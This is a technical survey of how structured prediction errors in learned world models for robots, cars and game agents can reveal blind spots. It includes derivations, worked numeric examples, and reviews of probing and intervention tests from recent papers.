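# Structured Prediction Errors as Evidence of Blind Spots in Learned World Models

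## World models, their prediction errors and their blind spots

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, given what it has observed so far and the action it takes. The agent may be a robot arm, a simulated walker or a car. Engineers train world models so that a program can predict the results of actions before a machine carries them out, which is cheaper than trying them in the world and, for a car, safer. The real observation arrives a moment after each prediction, and the two never match exactly. Most of the mismatch is harmless, but sometimes the errors follow a pattern. For example, they may keep the same sign for several seconds or appear only when the car brakes. Such a pattern suggests that the model is missing something in the environment that affects the outcome.

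### The parts of a world model

An encoder compresses each observation, usually a camera image, into a latent state, which is a list of numbers far shorter than the image. A predictor takes the latent state and an action and computes the next latent state. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, write these two learned parts as

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t),$$

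where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ the action, $z_t$ the latent state (192 numbers in their system) and the hat marks a prediction.

To predict more than one step ahead, the program feeds $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ back into the predictor with the next action and repeats the process, which is called a rollout. Errors made early in a rollout carry into all later predictions. How fast they grow depends on the architecture. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of predictor on simple physical tasks. One, which computes each state only from the state just before, had low error over short rollouts, but its error then grew exponentially. The error of the other three grew less with rollout length.

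The planner is the procedure that scores candidate action sequences with the world model and picks one. In LeWorldModel, the user supplies a picture of the goal, and the encoder turns it into a goal state $z_g$. The planner draws random action sequences, rolls each one out for $H$ steps and scores it by $\|\hat{z}_H - z_g\|^2$, the squared distance between where the rollout ends and the goal. It keeps the best sequences, draws a new batch around them and repeats. The machine then carries out only the first few actions of the best sequence before the planner starts again from a new observation. Replanning limits the error that builds up over long rollouts, but it doesn't remove a mistake that the model repeats at every step.

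A planner also searches over many candidate plans and tends to find those whose results the model overestimates. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues noted in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) that a purely deterministic predictor makes it easy for a planner to exploit such inaccuracies.

### Two designs

That 2018 work introduced the recurrent state-space model, which the Dreamer line of agents took over. It splits the state in two. One part, $h_t$, is a deterministic memory that a recurrent neural network updates at every step. The other part, $z_t$, is a random draw, which lets the model represent several possible futures. In the version of Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the paper that presented DreamerV3, the core is

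$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t).$$

Unlike $p$, the distribution $q$ uses the new image $x_t$, so the gap between them is a prediction error in latent space. Training shrinks this gap, but DreamerV3 stops penalising it below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so even a well-trained model can show some mismatch in normal operation.

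A decoder reconstructs the image from $h_t$ and $z_t$, and other outputs predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Reconstruction makes the latent state keep visible detail, whether or not it matters for control. DreamerV3 trains one network, the actor, to choose actions on rollouts of 16 steps, and a second network, the critic, to estimate the rewards after those steps. It does not search for a plan at run time, so an error in the world model affects behaviour through training instead. Dreamer 4, the newest in the line, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), uses a transformer both to compress video frames and to predict them. Its compressor still learns by reconstruction, filling in masked parts of the frames.

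As *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains, joint-embedding models predict the representation of what comes next without generating an observation. LeWorldModel, for example, is trained to minimise $\|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$. On its own, this objective can be minimised perfectly by an encoder that maps every image to the same point, a failure known as collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent collapse in LeWorldModel by adding a second term that pushes the latent states to spread out in a Gaussian distribution. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids it by using DINOv2, a vision network that other researchers had already trained on a large stock of images, as an encoder that stays frozen while the predictor learns. People can attach a decoder to view DINO-WM's predictions, but the planner never uses it.

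A world model's design affects how easily its errors can be interpreted. With a decoder, an engineer can subtract the predicted image from the real one. In a joint-embedding model, the error exists only in latent coordinates. In LeWorldModel, the same training run produces both the prediction and the target, so training can lower the error by discarding information that is hard to predict. In an extreme case, reported in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the anti-collapse term from LeWorldModel. Its prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but its success rate also fell on every task.

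A healthy model, too, is more sensitive to some changes than others. Maes and colleagues measured LeWorldModel's prediction error when impossible events occurred in three simulated environments. The error rose sharply when an object teleported, but the rise was weaker and not statistically significant when an object abruptly changed colour. This insensitivity to colour is probably desirable for pushing blocks around a table, but it would be dangerous if colour were the only sign of ice on a road.

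### Residuals, noise and ignorance

A residual is the observed value minus the model's prediction for one step. In latent space this is $r_{t+1} = z_{t+1} - \hat{z}_{t+1}$, and the same subtraction can be done in pixels or sensor readings. Unlike the squared loss, the residual keeps the sign and direction of the error. Error is structured when the residuals have a repeatable pattern over time, inputs or directions. It is low-rank when most of the residuals' variation lies in a few directions of a high-dimensional space (for example, three out of 192).

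The restriction to one step is meant to keep errors traceable. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between predictions that restart at each step from a state corrected by the latest observation and rollouts that run on the model's own output. By the twentieth step of such a rollout, twenty errors have mixed, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the harm.

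Residuals come from both noise and ignorance. Noise, often called aleatoric uncertainty, is variation that no model could predict from the available inputs. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is error that more data, other inputs or a better model would remove. Whether an error counts as noise or ignorance depends on the inputs. Nobody can predict where a ball in flight will be next from a single photograph, because the photograph does not show its velocity. A second photograph supplies the velocity, so error that looked like noise turns out to be ignorance. Li and colleagues make this point about pixels in general, which also leave out objects beyond the edge of the frame. They therefore ran most of their tests on the full physical state of deterministic environments, where nothing is hidden or random and any remaining error comes from the model.

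A common source of ignorance is poor coverage, which means the training data include too few samples from some region of states and actions. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM both learn from prerecorded data. Maes and colleagues require only that the recordings cover the environment's dynamics well enough, even if the behaviour in them is poor. More recordings can fix poor coverage, but they don't help if the encoder discards relevant information.

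### Three kinds of blind spot

A blind spot is a feature of the environment that affects outcomes but that the model does not encode, does not predict correctly, or does not use when choosing actions. Suppose a carmaker trains a car's world model only on dry roads. Grip never varies in the recordings, so the latent state has no variable for it. The car then brakes hard on a slippery patch. Researchers have tested a slippery road experimentally, but basic mechanics is enough to illustrate the problem.

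Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and the friction coefficient is 0.8 on dry road and 0.2 on the patch. The model predicts that full braking will reduce the speed by about 0.78 metres per second in each tenth of a second, but the actual reduction is about 0.20. The residual in speed is therefore +0.59 metres per second at every tenth-of-a-second step. These errors all have the same sign and lie along a single direction of the state, whereas noise would scatter around zero. They vanish when the car coasts, because a coasting car hardly uses its grip. The stopping distance in the plan is about 25 metres, but the true distance is about 102.

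The same accident can come about in three ways, and the residuals do not always tell them apart.

- **The feature is not encoded.** A dry road and a slippery one give the same latent state, so no predictor, however good, can tell them apart. This is the case just described.
- **The feature is encoded but wrongly predicted.** The camera picks up the sheen of the wet surface and the latent state changes with it, but the predictor still applies dry-road braking. The residuals may look just the same. The repair is different, since the encoder can stay as it is.
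- **The feature is predicted but ignored by the planner.** The rollout correctly shows the car sliding over the lane marking, but the planner's score counts only the distance to the destination. Here the residual is zero, and no study of prediction errors will find the fault.

Min and colleagues built a test that partly distinguishes these. From one starting state, they ran 300 candidate action sequences in the simulator and ranked them by how close each came to the goal. They then compared that ranking with the planner's scores, computed once from the predicted end states and once from encodings of the real ones. On Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, LeWorldModel's scores had a rank correlation of 0.464 with the simulator ranking when computed from predictions and 0.975 when computed from encoded real outcomes. The encoder had therefore kept the information needed to rank the sequences,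 but the predictor had lost it. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, even the encoded real outcomes gave an uninformative ranking in all five model families they tried. The predictor therefore can't be the only cause of failure on that task, but the test doesn't show whether the encoder dropped the cube's position or the distance-to-goal score failed to use it.

The car example also shows that prediction errors can change from noise to ignorance within a second. If the ice is invisible, no model could have predicted the first slip from the camera, so the first residual is noise by the definition above. After a few tenths of a second, the grip can be inferred from recent speeds. A model with memory and some experience of varied roads would then adjust, so an error that persists past that point is ignorance. Worn brakes would produce much the same series of residuals as ice.

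The first question is whether patterned errors show what the model cannot represent, or only that something is wrong. The second is whether they can be used to detect a bad plan in time. This is harder for the car, because it gets its first informative residual only after it has begun to brake.

### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians have long plotted the residuals of a fitted line, because a curve in the residuals means that the line lacks a term. Control engineers applied the same idea to detecting faults in running machinery. Their standard tool is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks a system's hidden state by predicting each measurement and then using the prediction error to correct its estimate. Engineers call these errors innovations. Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, explains that the innovations are white, meaning that each is uncorrelated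 with the ones before, if the filter's model is correct, and are not white if the model is wrong. Mehra and Peschon had proposed in 1971 to detect faults by testing the innovations for whiteness, along with chi-squared and other tests. The link to current systems is fairly direct, since Hafner and colleagues likened the recurrent state-space model to a non-linear Kalman filter. But the result that Willsky describes assumes a linear model with known noise levels, and a neural network meets neither condition. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, used prediction error to create curiosity. In the basic scheme, a controller earns a reward whenever the world model's expectation differs from reality, so it seeks out situations that the model predicts badly. Schmidhuber also recognized that in a partly random environment the controller keeps returning to the inherently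 unpredictable parts, where the errors stay large and the model never improves.

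## What a pattern in the errors can and cannot prove

On the icy patch, all the car's residuals lay along one direction because one missing quantity, grip, produced them. The same reasoning applies to any hidden quantity that pushes the next observation in a fixed direction. But other faults can produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone does not identify its cause.

### How a missing factor produces low-rank error

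Let $x$ stand for everything the model receives at one step, namely the past observations and the chosen action. Suppose the next observation is

$$o_{t+1} = g(x) + b\,u + \varepsilon,$$

where $g(x)$ is the part that depends on the inputs, $u$ is a hidden scalar such as grip, and $b$ is the direction in which $u$ moves the observation. The noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of everything else and has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome given the inputs, $g(x) + b\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid x]$. Subtracting it from the observation leaves

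$$r = b\,\tilde{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \tilde{u} = u - \mathbb{E}[u \mid x].$$

Only the part of $u$ that the inputs do not predict enters the residual. If that part has variance $s^2$, the covariance matrix of the residuals, which records how their components vary together, is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r) = s^2\, b b^\top + \sigma^2 I.$$

The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are the variances along its main directions. The eigenvalue along $b$ is $s^2\|b\|^2 + \sigma^2$, which is larger than the eigenvalue $\sigma^2$ shared by every direction perpendicular to $b$.

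Take 10 dimensions, noise variance 1, $b$ of unit length and $s^2 = 5$. One eigenvalue is 6 and the other nine are 1. They add up to 15, so the top direction holds 6/15, or 40%, of the error. Without the hidden factor, each direction would hold 10%. (In a finite sample, chance alone makes some eigenvalues larger than others, so a real analysis also needs a statistical test.)

Partial information about the hidden factor weakens the pattern without removing it. Suppose engineers add a sensor whose reading correlates at 0.8 with $\tilde{u}$, and the model makes the best linear use of it. The reading accounts for 64% of the variance, so $s^2$ falls from 5 to 1.8. The top eigenvalue is now 2.8, and its share of the error is 24%.

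The covariance gives the direction $b$ but does not identify $u$. For example, a single eigenvalue can combine the effects of ice and worn brakes. The covariance can also miss the error during a single slide, because the grip hardly changes and the usual calculation subtracts the resulting constant offset. The engineer has to pool residuals from many drives on different surfaces, or look at the average residual as well.

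### The orthogonality principle

The covariance calculation ignores the inputs. A more informative check is whether the inputs predict the residuals. According to the orthogonality principle, the residual of the best possible predictor under squared error is uncorrelated with every function of its inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\,h(x)] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } h.$$

The proof is short. Take one component of the residual and suppose that some $h$ breaks the rule. Add $c\,h(x)$ to the prediction. The mean squared error becomes

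$$\mathbb{E}[(r - c\,h)^2] = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - 2c\,\mathbb{E}[r h] + c^2\,\mathbb{E}[h^2].$$

If a second model $h$ can predict the first model's residuals $r$ from the same inputs, then adding $ch$ to the first model's predictions, with $c = \mathbb{E}[rh]/\mathbb{E}[h^2]$, lowers the mean squared error by $\mathbb{E}[rh]^2/\mathbb{E}[h^2]$. The first model therefore missed something it could have learned from those inputs. The second model has to succeed on fresh data, because a flexible network can fit the noise in the residuals it trains on.

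The conclusion holds for the data on which the engineer measures the residuals. On the icy stretch, the brake command predicts the error in the car's predicted speed. Adding a fixed correction at every step of full braking removes the error there, but the same correction would be wrong on a dry road.

If a model has memory, its inputs include past observations, so its past residuals are functions of its inputs. Correlation between successive residuals then violates the principle. Control engineers check for the same correlation with the whiteness test. If a model receives only the current frame, correlated residuals may instead mean that it needs a longer history.

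*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for classifiers that output the probability of a yes-or-no answer. An output of $p$ implies an average squared error of $p(1-p)$. If a second program can predict the actual error better than this formula does, then the classifier's probabilities are wrong on average for some identifiable group of inputs. The converse also holds. A second program with extra inputs, such as patient histories that an X-ray classifier never received, can find more flaws. A program that succeeds with only the original inputs shows that the classifier could have done better with them, but one that needs the histories shows only that new inputs would help.

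Gollakota and colleagues also describe an exception, a classifier that always outputs 1/2. Its squared error is 1/4 on every input, so its loss is perfectly predictable even if its answers are useless. If the input fully determines the right answer, it also determines whether the signed residual is +1/2 or −1/2. An engineer who records only the size of the error would miss this pattern.

The 10-dimensional example satisfies the orthogonality principle because $\tilde{u}$ is by construction the part of $u$ that the inputs do not predict. A model can therefore be the best possible one for its inputs and still have 40% of its error in one direction. It can improve without new inputs if and only if its current inputs predict its residuals. Low-rank residuals that the inputs do not predict come from either a hidden factor or noise that happens to be low-dimensional.

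### Rival causes of the same pattern

A low-rank pattern does not establish a missing factor, because several other faults produce residuals of the form $r = b\,w + \varepsilon$ with a different quantity $w$ in place of $\tilde{u}$:

- **Thin coverage.** If the recordings contain little steering, the model may learn the wrong coefficient for it. The error is then proportional to the steering command and lies along one direction. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, attribute most implausible rollouts to thin coverage.
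- **Unfinished training.** A wrong coefficient can also remain because training stopped early or the network is too small.
- **A faulty sensor or actuator.** A drifting speedometer produces error along the speed axis alone. A motor that delivers a varying share of the commanded force produces error along the direction in which that motor acts.
- **Low-dimensional noise.** Crosswind gusts push a drone sideways and hardly affect its other coordinates. No model could predict them from the camera.

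If $w$ has variance 5 and $b$ has unit length, all of these give the same eigenvalues, 6 and 1, as the missing factor. To tell the causes apart, the engineer has to change something and see whether the pattern changes.

| Cause | Intervention | Result that points to this cause | Justifies "cannot represent"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin coverage | Collect more data in the region with the errors and retrain | The error falls with the same inputs and network | No |
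| Unfinished training | Train longer on the same data | The error falls | No |
| Network too small | Train a larger model on the same data | The error falls, although longer training did not help | Only for the smaller network |
| Feature encoded but wrongly predicted | Probe the latent state for the feature | The probe recovers the feature, yet predictions of how it changes are wrong | No |
| Feature dropped by the encoder | Probe both the latent state and the raw observations | Only the raw observations yield the feature | Yes, for this trained encoder |
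| Feature missing from the inputs | Add an input that measures it | The error falls, although more data and a larger model did not help | Yes, for the original inputs |
| Faulty sensor or actuator | Swap the part, or compare it with a second instrument | The pattern follows the part | No |
| Low-dimensional noise | Repeat the same action from the same state | The outcomes scatter along $b$ as widely as the residuals do | No, since there is nothing to predict |

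#### Adding an input

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary camera shows the wax melting but not its temperature. They fitted a probe, a small separate model that tries to recover a feature from the encoded observation, and measured how much of the uncertainty about overheating it removed. The score was 0.221 for the ordinary camera and 0.801 for an infrared camera, where 1 would mean that no uncertainty remained. A safety filter that used the model with only the ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With the infrared image as an added input, the filter lifted it every time.

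However, better behaviour does not prove that the model has gained the missing information. Kim and colleagues trained a third model that received only camera images but had to reconstruct infrared ones during training. Its probe score was 0.15, yet its filter also lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had learned that lifting is the safe response without learning to tell when the wax is hot, and it lifted earlier and at more varied temperatures than the filter with the infrared camera. Tests for a missing input should therefore check whether the feature becomes recoverable and the prediction error falls, as well as whether the robot succeeds.

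An added input can also help when the original inputs already contained the feature. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three image-based models on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart must swing a pole upright. The models received the true velocities at the start of each rollout, and the test measured how much of the variation in the real latent states the rollout reproduced. With the velocities, the score at ten steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8% for TD-MPC2, an agent whose latent model also learns from rewards, and from 96.7% to 99.6% for LeWorldModel. DreamerV3 did not improve, perhaps because the velocities reached only the part of the model that processes the new image.

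Supplying velocity to TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel helped whether they received three successive frames or only one. Velocity can be estimated from three frames, and a probe recovered it from the models' latent states with about a tenth of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. With a single frame, the error was about 130% of the control's, so velocity was effectively absent. The improvement therefore shows that velocity mattered and that the models did not already have it in a good enough form, but it does not show that the images lacked it.

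In a further experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ruled out missing information as a cause of failure. They passed the simulator's full state through an invertible non-linear function of up to three layers, which scrambles the coordinates but loses no information. LeWorldModel solved the task from the raw state and after one layer of scrambling, but failed after two or three. Large errors can therefore arise even when the input contains every relevant variable.

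#### Probing the latent state

A probe can show that a feature is present but is weaker evidence that one is absent. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) uses probes in stages to separate what the encoder lost from what the predictor got wrong. The first stage checks that a linear probe recovers the feature from real encoded states. The second runs different actions in the simulator and checks that the probe detects their real effects. The third compares the model's predicted effects with the real ones, but only if both checks succeed.

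Three LeWorldModel runs on Cheetah, a simulated running robot, passed the first two checks for torso speed, but their predicted effects after five steps were less accurate than a prediction of no effect. The predicted change in the latent state as a whole pointed roughly the right way, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change, but the component that encoded torso speed was almost perpendicular to the true effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. The latent state encoded torso speed and the predictor changed it wrongly, so it would have been wrong to conclude that the model could not represent it. The runs passed the second check only weakly, though, since the probe accounted for 13% to 20% of the variation in the real effects. Five runs of another model, PreJEPA, predicted effects less accurately than the probe could read them from real outcomes, but showed no such severe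 distortion.

A probe also has to target the variable that drives the outcome. In a second task by Kim and colleagues, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. The camera showed almost perfectly whether rice had already spilled (probe score 0.962), but the camera-only model still gave a spill less than a 20% chance on more than half of the action sequences that caused one. The hidden variable was whether the bottle was full, and a probe for spills would not have revealed that it was missing.

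When a probe fails to find a feature, the latent state may still contain it in a form the probe can't extract. Linear probes are especially limited in this way. There is more direct evidence of a blind spot when two situations differ in the feature and lead to different outcomes under the same action, but produce the same latent state.

#### Enlarging the model

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, distinguish approximation error, which arises when no setting of the network's weights gives the truth, from estimation bias, which arises when a good setting exists but training does not reach it. They note that approximation error vanishes for many types of deep network, because these can approximate almost any function if they are large enough. A claim that a large world model "cannot represent" something is therefore usually about its inputs or encoder rather than the predictor's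 capacity.

The model's own noise estimate is a poor guide to whether its errors come from randomness in the data. In a synthetic example by Jiménez and colleagues, an ensemble of networks failed to fit a steep part of a curve where the data had almost no noise. The estimated noise was high there because it included the networks' systematic error.

#### Repeating the action

Repeated, independent labels for the same input separate noise from the other causes of error. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a group of X-rays a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, in which case the model is failing to tell them apart. One doctor's label per scan can't distinguish these cases. If two doctors label each scan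 independently, they disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

The same idea works for residuals. Two runs from the same complete state share the hidden $\tilde{u}$ but not the noise, so the average product of their residuals is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_1 r_2^\top] = s^2\, b b^\top.$$

In the 10-dimensional example, this matrix has an eigenvalue of 5 along $b$ and 0 elsewhere. If independent gusts had caused the pattern, the matrix would be zero. A non-zero matrix rules out independent noise but not the other causes, since a wrong coefficient or a steady sensor fault also produces errors that repeat.

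The test depends on holding the hidden factor $u$ fixed across runs. If an engineer restores only what the camera shows, $u$ takes a new value on each run and its effect looks like noise. Min and colleagues avoided this problem in a simulator by restoring its complete state, including hidden velocities and contacts between objects, before running each alternative action sequence. On a real road, the nearest equivalent is to brake twice on the same patch within a few minutes.

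### A variable that never varied

All of these tests need residuals to work with, and the most dangerous blind spots may leave none. Consider two worlds. In World A, grip affects braking. In World B, it has no effect, and every car simply brakes as it does on a dry road. Suppose all the recordings come from dry roads, so that $u$ always has the same value $u_0$. World A then produces

$$o_{t+1} = g(x) + b\,u_0 + \varepsilon,$$

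and since $b\,u_0$ is a constant, World B produces the same observations with $g(x) + b\,u_0$ as its ordinary dynamics. The two worlds generate every possible dataset with equal probability. Training depends only on the dataset and on random choices such as the initial weights, so it yields the same models with the same probabilities, and those models have the same residuals on further dry-road data. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time in World B therefore raises an alarm 5% of the time in World A. More dry-road data or a better statistic cannot change this, whereas braking once on ice could.

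*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a minimal example. A hidden coin flip determines the label at one input, but every training example comes from another input, where the labels are random. No amount of this training data reduces the uncertainty about the coin, while one observation at the first input removes it. Comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies doesn't reveal the problem either. Young therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data would remove from ignorance that only data from elsewhere would remove.

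Rare variation is nearly as bad as no variation. If one in 10,000 braking events happens on ice, a sample of 1,000 events has a 90% chance of including none on ice.

A variable that varies in the recordings can also leave no trace in the errors if it always varies together with something else. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for actions. Suppose the latent state follows $z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t$ plus noise, and the recorded driver always chose $a_t = K z_t$. For any matrix $D$, a model with $A + DK$ in place of $A$ and $B - D$ in place of $B$ makes the same predictions on the recordings, because the two changes cancel. Its predictions differ for any action where $D(a_t - K z_t) \neq 0$, and a planner tries such actions.

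A little variation in the actions removes the exact ambiguity but leaves the model poorly constrained. Let $\rho$ be the variance of the actions in their least varied direction, given the state. Zhang and colleagues prove that some predictor has an excess error of only $\delta$ on the recorded behaviour but $\delta/\rho$ on actions that vary with unit variance in every direction. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the error grows a hundredfold, to 0.1. The theorem assumes linear dynamics and Gaussian variables, and it doesn't show that training will find such a predictor. In their experiments, though, models trained without any such variation were accurate on recorded behaviour and had large errors on other actions.

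How the data were collected can also determine whether a model recovers the state itself. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) reports that the state of Reacher's two-jointed arm was recoverable when random motion covered the possible states evenly, but not when the recordings came from a policy that pursued goals, because they covered too narrow a range of states.

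### Non-linear models

The derivation assumed that $u$ always pushes in the same direction. In a non-linear system, the direction depends on the state and the action, so pooling the residuals weakens the pattern. Suppose the hidden factor in the 10-dimensional example pushes along one direction half the time and along a perpendicular direction the other half. The covariance then has two eigenvalues of 3.5 and eight of 1, and each of the two strong directions accounts for 23% of the error. If the push is spread evenly over all ten directions, every eigenvalue is 1.5 and the pattern vanishes, although the hidden factor causes as much error as before. Grouping the residuals by similar states and actions can recover the pattern, but it leaves fewer samples in each group.

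When a missing feature has nonlinear effects, the number of strong directions in the errors may differ from the number of missing features. For example, a hidden load that shifts one coordinate in proportion to its weight and another in proportion to the square of its weight produces two directions, even though only one feature is missing.

Noise alone also produces an uneven spectrum, because an encoder stretches it in some directions and compresses it in others. If the noise has variance 1 in each of ten directions and the encoder stretches one of them by a factor of 2.45, the variance along that direction becomes 6. The eigenvalues are again 6 and nine 1s, but here the model is missing nothing. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also found that velocity errors grew with speed, even in models that received the full physical state. The residuals of the same model in similar states where it is known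 to work are therefore a better baseline than a flat spectrum.

The orthogonality principle also holds for non-linear models, because it covers every function of the inputs. It applies to a joint-embedding model once the encoder is fixed after training, but only within the latent coordinates. If the encoder has discarded the direction $b$, the latent residual contains no direct trace of $u$, however much $u$ changes the real observation.

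## Collecting errors in observation space and in latent space

If the encoder discards a visible feature, that feature still appears in pixel residuals but not in latent residuals. However, a small object adds very little to the total pixel residual. The choice of where to measure the error therefore limits which blind spots an engineer can find, as do the number of steps the model predicts ahead and the policy that chooses actions during recording.

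### Pixel error and small objects

In a black image of 64 by 64 pixels, a white ball of 4 by 4 pixels fills 16 of the 4,096 pixels, or 0.4%. If black is 0 and white is 1, a prediction that leaves out the ball but is otherwise correct has a total squared error of 16, an average of 0.004 per pixel. A prediction that includes the ball but makes every pixel 1/16 too bright has the same total. Drawing the ball in the wrong place gives a total of 32, twice the error of leaving it out, because 16 pixels lack the ball and 16 others wrongly show it.

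Squared error also favours blurry predictions. Suppose the ball will go to one of two places with equal probability. A prediction that picks one place has an error of 0 half the time and 32 the other half, or 16 on average. A prediction with a half-bright ball in both places always has an error of 8. With ten equally likely places, the best prediction is ten balls at a tenth of full brightness, which gives an error of 14.4, only slightly less than the 16 for predicting no ball. A faint or missing ball in the predicted image can therefore mean that the model neglects the ball or only that it can't predict where the ball will go.

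*Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) notes that when every pixel has equal weight, a model is barely penalised for neglecting a small but important part of the state. Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in the video game Hollow Knight, where STORM, a transformer-based world-model agent, reconstructed the background accurately but missed the player and the enemy. The researchers then gave STORM extra features that a separate vision network extracted for a few labelled objects. On 13 Atari games where that network could find all the decisive objects, the average score rose from 148% to 186% of the human level. On 13 others it hardly changed (81% to 83%). The extra features came from high-resolution frames, though, so some of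 the gain may be due to sharper images.

The same work describes Atari games as simple enough for DreamerV3 and STORM to capture their dynamics almost perfectly. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, found otherwise. They reproduced five agents, including those two, and saw visible failures in the rollouts of every world model. In DreamerV3's the ball disappeared, and in another model's it reversed direction for no reason. As a partial remedy, they added a training loss that averages the squared error over the ball's pixels alone:

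$$L_{\text{ball}} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{p \in B} (\hat{x}_p - x_p)^2,$$

where $B$ is the set of pixels that the real ball covers. The loss is zero in frames without a ball. In the example above, a missing ball now costs 1 instead of 0.004. Policies trained entirely inside the resulting models scored 6 to 12 points higher in four of the five cases, on Pong's scale from −21 to 21, but were still far from the maximum.

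An engineer can use the same formula to record errors, but it misses a false ball that the model draws somewhere else, and somebody has to know in advance which object to mask. *StarWM* (2026) addresses the second problem with a model that learns which image regions to reconstruct. The model's attention grid has only 8 by 8 cells, which can be too coarse for tiny objects. On a 64-by-64 image, one cell would cover four times the area of the ball.

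An object can also vanish before the model predicts anything. *IntPhys 2* (2025) examined how the video model Cosmos reconstructs its input frames. After a few frames, Cosmos no longer reconstructed a ball properly, although the ball was still in view. The paper suggests that the ball's small size may be the cause but calls this speculative. Comparing each real frame with its reconstruction, as the paper did, separates what the encoder and decoder lose from what the predictor gets wrong.

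### Latent error and the dropped ball

The main reason to measure errors in latent space is that an encoder can filter out irrelevant detail. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compared two models of a point moving in a plane, one predicting latent states and the other predicting observations. As unpredictable noise and the number of planning steps increased, the latent model kept a noticeably higher success rate.

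*VJEPA* (2026) explains in a short derivation why training permits this filtering. Let $s_t$ be the useful part of the state and $n_t$ a nuisance. Once $s_t$ is known, $n_t$ does not help predict the future latent state, so a latent state without $n_t$ reaches the same optimal loss as one with it. But what counts as a nuisance depends on what the encoder keeps, and the encoder may also discard something that matters for control.

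Suppose each frame of Pong shows a score $c_t$ and a ball, and the encoder keeps only the score, so that $z_t = \varphi(c_t)$. The residual is

$$r_{t+1} = \varphi(c_{t+1}) - \mathrm{pred}(\varphi(c_t), a_t).$$

The ball's position appears in neither term. As long as the score stays the same and the predictor predicts no change, the residual is zero, whether the ball flies straight, jumps across the screen or vanishes. The ball affects the residual only indirectly, when it gets past a paddle and changes the score, which the predictor cannot predict. The recording then shows long stretches of zero error with occasional jumps along the direction that encodes the score. An engineer could easily mistake this pattern for random scoring.

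Velocity can be lost in a similar way. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) studies joint-embedding models without memory. Such a model predicts the same future for two situations that look identical in one frame, even if their objects move at different speeds. The latent residual has no velocity component, but it does show the position error one step later.

Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, found that a trained world model's latent state can lose track of the ball. They trained LeWorldModel with its default settings on a synthetic Pong and then probed the latent state. On their scale, 0 means that the probe recovers a feature perfectly and 1 that it does no better than guessing the average. The error was 0.003 for the score and 0.999 for the ball. An encoder with random weights had an error of only 0.143 for the ball, so training had removed information that was there at the start.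 The latent state had enough room for the ball, since it has 192 numbers and the game has only six state variables apart from velocities. In a second game, the probe error for a jumping dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps and was back at 1.0 by step 20,000, which could not be seen in the training loss. Tuning the settings reduced the ball's error in Pong to 0.163 but left other features missing in the harder games.

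Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) prove in *Predictive Closure* that, among the sets of features that fit its capacity, an ideally trained encoder keeps the one whose current values carry the most information about that set's own next values. It can therefore keep a traffic light that changes at random if the light's colour helps predict whether a cyclist will stop, so the common explanation that these encoders drop whatever they cannot predict is incomplete. The encoder is likely to drop a random feature that helps predict nothing else, even if a good decision depends on it. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) tested such a feature, a hard-to-predict binary cue that determined which action earned a reward. Encoders trained only on prediction did not keep the cue, with latent states of 16 to 1,024 numbers. The latent states still varied in many directions,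 so a check for overall collapse would have missed the loss.

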